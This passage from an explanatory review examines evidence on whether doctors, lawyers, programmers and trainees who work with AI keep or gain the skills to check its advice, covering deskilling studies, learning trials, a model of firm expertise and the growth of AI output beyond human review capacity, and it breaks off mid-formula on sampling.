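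The evidence on experienced professionals is thin, and the two most relevant studies had opposite results. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors found growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it than before, though they may not have lost skill. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI writing tool for three months did better than their colleagues at correcting a faulty draft without the tool.

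### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is much older than language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants whose designers saw operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. That left the operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the machinery and taking over when it failed.

Taking over is harder than running the plant on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong and the normal procedure may not work. But operators used to get their practice by running the plant on ordinary days. Bainbridge argued that someone with years of experience who then spends years monitoring may be, in effect, inexperienced when they take the controls. This applies to thinking as well as to manual control. Operators who only monitor rarely use their knowledge, which makes it harder to recall, and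 they rarely test their ideas about the process by acting on them and seeing what happens.

Vigilance experiments had also shown that even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. So the more reliable the automation, the less likely a person is to notice when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training.

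A radiologist who works with AI might get worse at reading a scan alone, at spotting errors in someone else's reading, or at paying attention to the fortieth scan of the day. One of these abilities can decline without the others. An editor who hasn't written a novel for years can still tell an author why a chapter fails, and an excellent surgeon may be a bored and careless supervisor. Auditing AI advice depends most directly on spotting errors and staying alert, but studies have mostly measured whether people can do the task alone, because that is much easier to test.

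### What pilots kept and what they lost

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing human work, describes the evidence from aviation as the best established. In the main experiment it cites, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

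Most of this tests whether pilots can do the task unaided, though recognising a failed instrument is close to spotting an error. The experiment also examined attention, and Margondai and colleagues cite it as evidence that automation makes pilots' minds wander more. It tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they had been before. But the pattern is discouraging for doctors and lawyers, whose work is much more like the mental tasks than like steering.

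### Fewer growths found in Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths in the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

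The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, examined without it | After AI arrived, examined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
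| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors did lose skill, this is serious because missed adenomas stay in the patient.

The colonoscopy study was observational, although some papers cite it as a randomized test of skill loss, probably because the centres were taking part in a trial that assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. That trial could show whether AI helps during an examination. A randomized test of deskilling would have had to assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, but all the doctors in this study worked with it.

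### Had the doctors lost skill?

Margondai and colleagues summarise several objections, including that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection rates. The detection rate is the share of all examinations in which doctors found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had one, so the rate doesn't show how often doctors found an adenoma when there was one to find. Suppose that 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma. That would mean the doctors found one in 71% of those patients. If only 31.5% of the later patients had an adenoma, equally skilled doctors would have found one in 22.4% of all examinations, the rate that Budzyń and colleagues reported.

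The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived. So having older or more male patients in the first period does not fully explain the fall. But the reason for the examination also matters, because a patient examined after a positive screening test is more likely to have an adenoma than one examined for stomach pain.

The last column of the table adds to the doubt because, even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients would explain the fall in both groups, but lost skill could also explain it if AI made up for only about half of the loss.

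The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doing 74% more examinations may have led them to hurry the slow withdrawal of the camera, which is when doctors mainly look for adenomas. The study did not report withdrawal times. If they shortened, haste would be the obvious explanation. The case for deskilling would be considerably stronger if they stayed the same.

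Critics also point out that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate decline in finding them, and they may also be easier to see. The result for adenomas per colonoscopy is harder to explain, because doctors who overlook growths should find fewer in total.

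The small number of doctors is another problem. The confidence interval matches one calculated as if the 1,443 patients examined without AI were independent of each other, but the same 19 doctors did all the examinations, about 34 each in the second period. If a few of them performed worse than usual that winter, the overall rate would drop noticeably, so the interval is probably too narrow.

In an earlier trial, Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of AI did not help doctors detect more adenomas, so it is less clear why they would come to depend on it. However, people can rely on a tool that doesn't help them, as the physicians did when they followed meaningless labels for "Lyndsay syndrome".

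If AI did cause some of the decline, it was probably because the doctors got used to a tool that pointed things out and then searched less actively on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Lack of practice seems an unlikely cause. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in three months, about four fifths as many as before, and it is hard to believe that people with thousands of examinations behind them forgot what an adenoma looks like.

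That would be a loss of alertness, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. But the study measured only how well the doctors did the task unaided, so its results can't distinguish between the two. It also didn't test whether the doctors noticed the AI's mistakes, such as a growth it failed to mark. The study is therefore modest evidence about a skill related to auditing AI advice.

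### Patent lawyers and a draft full of errors

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of auditing skill in law. The study followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Two thirds, chosen at random, got an AI writing assistant called InFlow and guidance on using it. The others worked with their usual legal tools.

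Autor (2025) registered this trial in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, and the registration numbers match. Lawyers were to draft part of a patent and critique existing drafts, once at the start and again three months later. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper, lists the critique only at the end.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control, AI group) | AI group's advantage, in standard deviations |
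|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38 |
| Correcting a faulty draft, day 90 | Nobody | 29, 62 | 0.45 for seniors, none on average for juniors |

Lawyers with AI wrote better drafts than lawyers without it, but nobody tested whether the AI group could still draft as well alone. That group had the tool both times, so the drafting results don't measure deskilling.

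The critique is more informative. Each lawyer received a fictional, AI-generated patent draft full of errors of substance and style, and had to correct it without AI. They revised the title, the background, the claims and other parts, and wrote five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the errors in such drafts are what patent lawyers call "patent profanity", words like "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow a patent. For example, if a patent on a bicycle lamp describes a rechargeable battery as essential, a competitor could sell the same lamp with disposable batteries and argue that the patent doesn't cover it. The description reads well, so to spot the error a reviewer has to know how the wording would affect the patent in court.

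Senior lawyers, those with at least seven years' experience, scored 0.45 standard deviations higher if they had been using AI. The average senior in the AI group therefore scored above about 67% of seniors who had not been using it. Juniors showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes a split in their scores, with more strong scores and more low ones. The Signal, a newsletter, puts the advantage for all lawyers at 0.32 standard deviations, which is roughly what the separate results imply.

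The senior lawyers showed no sign of deskilling in the skill that matters most here. Why they did better is less clear. InFlow could give feedback on a draft as an editor or expert would and look for inconsistencies, so three months with it may have taught them what to look for. Autor's own explanation is that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" could turn working with AI into better skills (written comments to Lichtenberg, 2026, in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

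Time may also have played a part. On day 90, the lawyers had four hours for both the drafting and the critique. The AI group did the critique without AI, but if AI made their drafting quicker or less tiring, they had more time and energy left for the critique. Juniors would have had the same advantage but did not benefit on average, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### How far the patent result goes

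Only 24 juniors, seven of them in the control group, and 67 seniors completed the critique. A rough calculation, before any statistical adjustment, puts the seniors' margin of error at about half a standard deviation either way. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI did not badly damage their reviewing than that it improved it. The juniors' margin is so wide that a large gain or a large loss is possible, and the difference between juniors and seniors could be due to chance. That makes the trial weak evidence for Autor's description of AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

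Because the trial had no critique at the start, it also cannot show whether any lawyer got better or worse over the three months, and can only compare the groups at the end. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, and similar shares of both groups finished (67% and 69%), though the lawyers who dropped out could still have differed between the groups.

The scores measure the overall quality of each submission, not the share of the draft's errors that the lawyer caught. Two patent attorneys from another firm, who did not know which lawyers had used AI, rated each submission from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and whether the patent would hold up in court. A lawyer could earn a high rating by rewriting weak passages well while missing a serious error, and a lawyer who needlessly changed sound passages might lose little. The attorneys' ratings also agreed only moderately,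 with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. The researchers could get a much more direct measure from the same documents by listing the draft's errors and counting how many each lawyer corrected.

The lawyers also knew that they had a draft to correct, and it contained many errors, so the critique tested their knowledge more than their alertness.

Google's involvement is another reason for some caution. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and funded the study, that Autor's six co-authors work there, and that all the firms draft patents for the company. Blind grading limits how far this could bias the scores. Three months may also be too short for experienced lawyers to lose skill. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that it is a short time in a career, and a lawyer with 15 years of drafting experience has a lot to draw on.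 By contrast, Bainbridge's operators had spent years away from the controls.

### Longer use and wandering attention

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a case study covering a longer period, examined an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it. Reliance had made them complacent, so they paid less attention to what the software was doing and whether its output was right, which made them more reliant. Neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

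This case fits Bainbridge's argument closely and involves all three losses. But the evidence is people's accounts of events at one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before they started using the software. The software also followed fixed rules and gave no reasons, whereas a language model can explain its answer when asked.

That difference may matter, because people can also learn from an AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, describes an outage of an AI assistant for call-centre workers. During the outage, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they had it. This gain in unaided performance was measured over a longer time than a laboratory session. But handling chats quickly is very different from judging a diagnosis, and a worker could become faster without becoming better at noticing bad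 advice.

The evidence on alertness is less reassuring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI of differing quality. Yao notes that those with high-quality AI disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Bainbridge would have predicted this, and it can happen within one experiment, before anyone has had time to forget how to judge an application. Margondai and colleagues cite another study, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. These are self-reports, so they can't show how many errors the workers missed.

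Margondai and colleagues also compare the worry about deskilling with evidence on earlier technologies. Across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that technology makes people generally less able, though the link may also arise because people in cognitive decline stop using computers. The finding has little bearing on whether a particular doctor still recognises a particular growth, because someone can stay mentally sharp and still lose a skill they never use.

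Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The hospital equivalent is to have doctors work without AI on some days, which the Polish centres were already doing as part of their trial. If the fall in detection was a real effect of AI, regular unaided work did not prevent it, and the doctors may have needed feedback on what they were missing as well as practice.

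## Can people who learn their trade with AI learn to check it?

Someone who works with AI from the first day of training may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors, lawyers and accountants could lose. This is never-skilling, failing to learn a skill because AI did the work that normally teaches it. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, distinguishes it from being bad at prompting. A never-skilled dentist might be excellent with AI tools and pass every stage of training, yet be unable to read an X-ray or plan a treatment without them.

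Nobody seems to have followed trainees through years of learning with AI and then counted how many AI errors they caught. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. In some, people who had practised with AI did worse than others once they lost access to it, and in some they did better.

### What junior work teaches

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how a resident traditionally learns to treat a complicated fracture near a joint. The resident reads the scans, decides what is wrong, weighs the options and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. An AI could instead immediately classify the fracture and recommend a way to fix it. According to the article, the resident might then become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

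That may be too optimistic about how well trainees can verify AI advice. Suppose the AI recommends a metal plate for a fracture, but the skin over the joint is so swollen that it would heal badly if a surgeon cut through it today. A resident could check the AI's classification of the fracture against the scan and its choice of plate against a textbook, find both correct, and still miss the swelling. Residents will probably look at the skin if they once proposed operating too early and heard a senior surgeon explain why not, but those who have only ever approved an AI's plans won't have had that experience.

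Trainees can also pick up a distorted skill from faulty AI output. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "mis-skilling" and credits the term to Berzin and Topol. It is a particular problem for auditing, because a trainee who learned a mistake from an AI will see nothing wrong when the AI repeats it. A new clinician in Nairobi who learned from GPT-4o that an oxygen saturation of 95% is abnormal would have no other figure to compare it with.

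### Evidence that learning with AI does harm

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers learn a new tool with AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the trial as its own research. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct version on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

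The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the second group's score, though summaries often call it a 17% drop. It was widest on the debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and diagnose errors in code. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

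Anthropic's explanation is that the engineers without AI ran into more errors, including some caused by misunderstanding Trio, and had to fix them. Those with AI varied widely in what they learned.

| How they used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
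| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as those who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So the loss seems to have come from handing the work to the AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, and weaker ones may have been more likely to hand it over. The four engineers who let the AI do their debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, which would be a bad sign for auditing if a larger group showed the same result.

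*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with members of the public. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of the final three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

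Part of that gap arose because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI but kept those who had copied the AI's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers selected people with a test beforehand instead. The gap in solving shrank to six points (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, people who had used AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

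In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers were worse at fractions to begin with.

A reviewer who gives up on a difficult check lets the error through. But the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. A lawyer who might have to answer to a judge has more reason to keep going.

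There is little evidence on longer use. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, found that students who reported depending more on AI scored lower on a questionnaire about diagnostic thinking. The questionnaire relies on students' own descriptions of how they think and does not measure how often they are right. Yao found that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI caused the change.

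### Evidence that it helps

Law professors at the University of Minnesota expected to find harm from AI but found the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026) gave about 100 second- and third-year students four tasks on property conditions that bind later owners, a subject the students didn't know. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students had 75 minutes to turn five sources into a memo explaining the legal rule. They then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory, spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, and had 20 minutes to revise that answer.

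Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the opening memo. The researchers told these students to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. Nobody had AI for the middle two tasks. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students with AI wrote opening memos that were 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on the client's problem once they no longer had AI.

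In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the later advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the opening memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding lasted. But students could consult their opening memos while they worked on the client's problem, so those who had used AI had better notes. That would produce the same pattern even if they understood the rule no better. The questions students answered from memory are a better test of understanding, and early AI use did no detectable harm to those answers.

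The revision stage was closer to auditing, because the students had to decide which of the AI's changes to accept. Weak answers tended to improve, but some of the strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students deferred to edits that subtly blurred the meaning of their answers. That is plausible, though strong answers would tend to score lower the second time anyway, because lucky grading had raised some of their first scores. Everyone revised with AI, so the trial has no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

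The next trial had a better test of memory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test straight afterwards, without notes or AI, those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

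Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and their gains lasted. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, so the finding about them is tentative. Students with access to AI also spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching.

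Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Coach not crutch*, found a benefit in much larger samples. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words, and most practised by rewriting a cover letter. One group had an AI tool that instantly revised the letter to fit the principles. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without help. The average person who had practised with AI did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later. The AI group had also typed far less during practice and reported less effort.

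A later experiment explained this result by showing that the benefit came from seeing a good example. People who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, and wrote nothing themselves, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. However, GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which probably inflated the AI groups' scores somewhat. When people chose which applicant they would rather interview, the advantage over practising alone was real but small (54% against 50%).

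### Why the results conflict

People who asked the AI for explanations or hints usually did as well as or better than those who had no AI, while people who asked for finished work usually did worse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these trials and finds the same pattern, but notes that none of them randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Curious or able people may both ask better questions and learn more.

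The timing of the tests explains less of the difference between studies. Shen and Tamkin found a loss within minutes, but Contractor and Reyes found a gain just as quickly. The study with the longest delay in Fan's review does point towards harm. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. If people remember more of what they learn through harder practice, as much research on learning suggests, same-day tests will tend to make AI look better for learning than it is.

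Another possible explanation is that the trials taught different kinds of things. People can learn nearly everything a good cover letter or a clear account of gene editing has to teach by reading it, but the answer to a fraction problem does not show how to solve it, and working code does not show which mistakes its author avoided. Lira and colleagues raise this point about mathematics and programming. This explanation fits the main results, although with so few trials many others would too.

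If it is right, professional training contains both kinds of learning. A law student can learn a lot from an AI's model memo. But a correct diagnosis is more like the answer to a fraction problem, because it does not show which other diseases the doctor considered or what ruled them out. A reviewer needs to know both to notice that an AI has left a disease out.

### From doing the work to checking it

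Nearly all these trials tested whether people could remember something or produce it. None measured how often people caught errors in AI output or how often they flagged correct output as wrong. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, and the engineers with AI fell furthest behind on those questions. The Minnesota revisions also involved judging AI output, but nobody counted the bad edits that students accepted or the good ones they rejected.

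Trainees who can't do a task well can sometimes still check it. Someone who never learned to draft a brief, for example, can look up its citations. Not having learned the skill should matter most for catching omissions and misapplied rules, where there is no such shortcut. In the patent trial, juniors who had used AI were on average no better than other juniors at correcting a faulty draft, which is a small warning.

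In the experiments that found benefits, the AI also gave people mostly good material to learn from. The Minnesota students could check it against five sources, and Lira and colleagues' tool did one simple job well. A trainee who learns a specialty largely from an AI will absorb some of its errors, and will do well on any test whose answer key contains the same errors. To find out whether such a trainee can audit AI advice, an examiner would have to test them on mistakes that this particular AI tends to make.

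### How sensible deference could leave a firm without experts

A trainee can make a sensible decision on every case and still fail to become an expert. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of every 100 cases and a trainee working alone is right in 70. Deferring avoids 25 mistakes per 100 cases, so on any given case the trainee ought to defer. After 1,000 cases, though, the trainee has passed on about 50 errors and had little practice at recognising them. With enough unaided practice, the same person might have been right in 90 of every 100. The AI would still be more accurate, but a person who makes different mistakes from the AI can catch some of its errors. If they caught half of them without rejecting good advice, 97.5% of the final answers would be right.

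Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, builds this idea into a mathematical model of a firm. It extends an earlier model by Caosun and Aral of a single worker, whose output p and skill S follow two equations:

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here u is how much the worker uses AI, from 0 to 1. In the first equation, α is the help that AI gives anyone, β is the help that grows with the user's own skill, and γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful. In the second equation, which describes learning and forgetting, skill moves at speed κ towards the worker's full potential, S̄, reduced by the share of work done with AI. Someone who always did 57% of their work with AI would settle at 43% of their potential.

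In Catrinescu's firm, half the tasks in 2022 are "codified", meaning the knowledge they need already exists in writing, and juniors do those. The rest need judgement that nobody has written down, and only seniors, who have at least 90% of full skill, can do them properly.

AI initially makes juniors about 49% more productive at their tasks and seniors about 19% more productive at theirs. If nothing else changed, the firm would need a third fewer juniors but only 16% fewer seniors. AI then gradually becomes able to do some of the seniors' tasks. Juniors using AI take over those tasks because they cost less than seniors, so juniors make up a growing share of the staff.

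Meanwhile, the firm trains fewer new seniors. In the model, a junior becomes a senior only through unaided practice on tasks that AI does not yet cover. By 2035, the firm has about 96% as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43% of their work without AI, and there is 87% as much uncovered work to practise on. Multiplying these gives 0.36, so the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the 2022 rate. Most of the fall comes from juniors delegating work to AI, and little from the shortage of suitable work.

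Because seniors retire slowly, the firm doesn't run short of them until 2032. It fails to do 1.5% of its work properly by 2035, and 9% by 2050. A manager judged on three years' results would see years of lower wage bills before any damage.

These dates are illustrative. Nobody has measured the share of codified tasks, the skill seniors need or how fast AI takes over seniors' work, so Catrinescu assumed values for them. If AI stopped taking over seniors' tasks, the model would predict only a lasting fall in demand for juniors. The model also keeps wages and demand fixed and assumes seniors never lose skill.

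The strongest assumption is that only unaided work builds skill. The second equation implies that anyone who does more than a tenth of their work with AI can never reach a senior's level. This is hard to reconcile with the students who learned more about gene editing with ChatGPT than without it, although remembering facts for a week is very different from expert judgement. Catrinescu concedes that juniors who work through an AI and answer for its mistakes may be learning where it fails, which is what an auditor needs to know. But if a senior has to approve the AI's work, the senior, not the junior, hears about the mistakes and learns from them.

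It is also unclear whether trainees defer as readily to an AI that is usually right. Catrinescu cites experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of answers in which people declined to judge fell from 35% to 1%. Nobody has yet repeated this with reliable advice, the case that matters for the model.

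Current job figures are weak evidence either way. Catrinescu cites US payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower by June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The model can produce such a gap, but so can simpler explanations in which AI replaces some junior work and expertise survives. A better test is whether entry-level job advertisements now list harder tasks, which Catrinescu says would confirm or refute the claim that firms must now train experts on their most difficult work. The most direct refutation would be a finding that trainees who used AI heavily for several years still matched their unaided peers on hard cases when working without it.

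### Protecting time to practise without AI

Several educators want trainees to learn the basics before they use AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps keep AI tools from new clinicians until they have basic competence, and then monitor their skills over time. AAMC, the association of US medical schools, reports milder guidance from an educator named Cho, who wants students to think for themselves before they consult AI and to learn to critique its output.

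*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes a three-stage sequence proposed by Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. Students would first show that they can reason independently, then practise finding and correcting an AI's errors, and only later learn to work with AI on real problems. This is the most relevant proposal for auditing because students would practise finding errors once they have the knowledge to do it.

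Catrinescu's version is for employers. Firms would have juniors do a fifth of the work that AI can't yet do, unaided. In the model, this raises the rate of new seniors from 0.36 to 0.59 of its old level, which is almost enough to replace those who leave. But for a team that had ten seniors and 14 juniors in 2022, the figures imply a wage bill about €60,000 a year higher in 2035 than without the scheme, and about €50,000 worth of additional work done badly or not at all. Catrinescu expects managers to avoid the scheme because of these costs.

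The closest thing to a test of these proposals comes from schools. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students practising maths either ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints but withheld solutions, or no AI. Catrinescu and Fan both report that, compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on a later exam without it. Those with the restricted version did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. So teachers may not need to ban AI to protect learning, if they can stop it from giving students the answer. But the exam tested students' own maths, not their ability to find mistakes in an AI's work.

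Practising without AI is also not enough by itself. In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, people who had practised alone for about four minutes wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which prompts to reflect on their work led to far fewer revisions than direct advice about what to change. Beginners often cannot see what is wrong with their own attempt, so someone has to tell them. The resident in the fracture example learns from a senior surgeon's objection as well as from making the plan.

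An AI could supply some of that correction, as long as the trainee attempts the task first. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The same arrangement might work for diagnosis or drafting, though an AI that marks trainees' work could also teach them its own mistakes.

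Nobody has compared these arrangements in professional training. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine told Cottingham that no one has done the matched comparisons of deskilling and learning in medicine. A group of hospitals could start by giving half of their new residents AI tools immediately and the other half after six months of supervised work without them. A year later, all the residents could review the same AI recommendations, some with planted errors, on cases they had never seen.

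## Can trained professionals supervise AI at scale?

An AI can produce more work than even well-trained professionals have time to check, and its work can be better than their own. Checking a sample helps with the volume, but it mainly shows how the system performs overall and leaves most individual outputs unread. To help people judge work that is better than their own, researchers have tried giving them AI assistance. The results so far are modest, and the people in these studies were not experts.

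### When output grows faster than review

Programmers were early to face the volume problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

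The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers to close the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. But the number that received a written comment also rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. So reviewers do not seem to have stopped working carefully. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals were probably fine, since a good change may need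 no comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this share is a poor measure of how many errors the reviewers caught, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer problems. It also leaves out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught many errors, but nobody measured what share of errors they or the human reviewers caught.

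He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads. Deciding in advance seems better than leaving a tired reviewer to decide by clicking "approve".

### What a sample can find

Utah is trying another approach, in which doctors gradually check less of an AI's work. In October 2026, the state began a 12-month pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

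In an earlier Utah pilot with similar stages, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state's medical board worried that the AI would do this without clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that, in the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors later check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

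A doctor who approves a prescription in advance can protect that patient. A doctor who reviews it afterwards can only correct a treatment that has already started, which is tolerable for an acne cream but would be much less so for a blood thinner. Reviewing a weekly sample doesn't directly protect most patients. It mainly shows whether the AI is making too many mistakes, so it is closer to auditing the system than to auditing advice. Some of the risk stays with the company, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

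The chance that a sample reveals an error depends on the reviewer as well as its size. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, H the reviewer's catch rate and n the number of outputs in the sample. For each output, the chance that it is wrong and the reviewer catches it is eH. The chance that this happens for none of the n outputs is (1 − eH)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

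1 − (1 − eH)ⁿ

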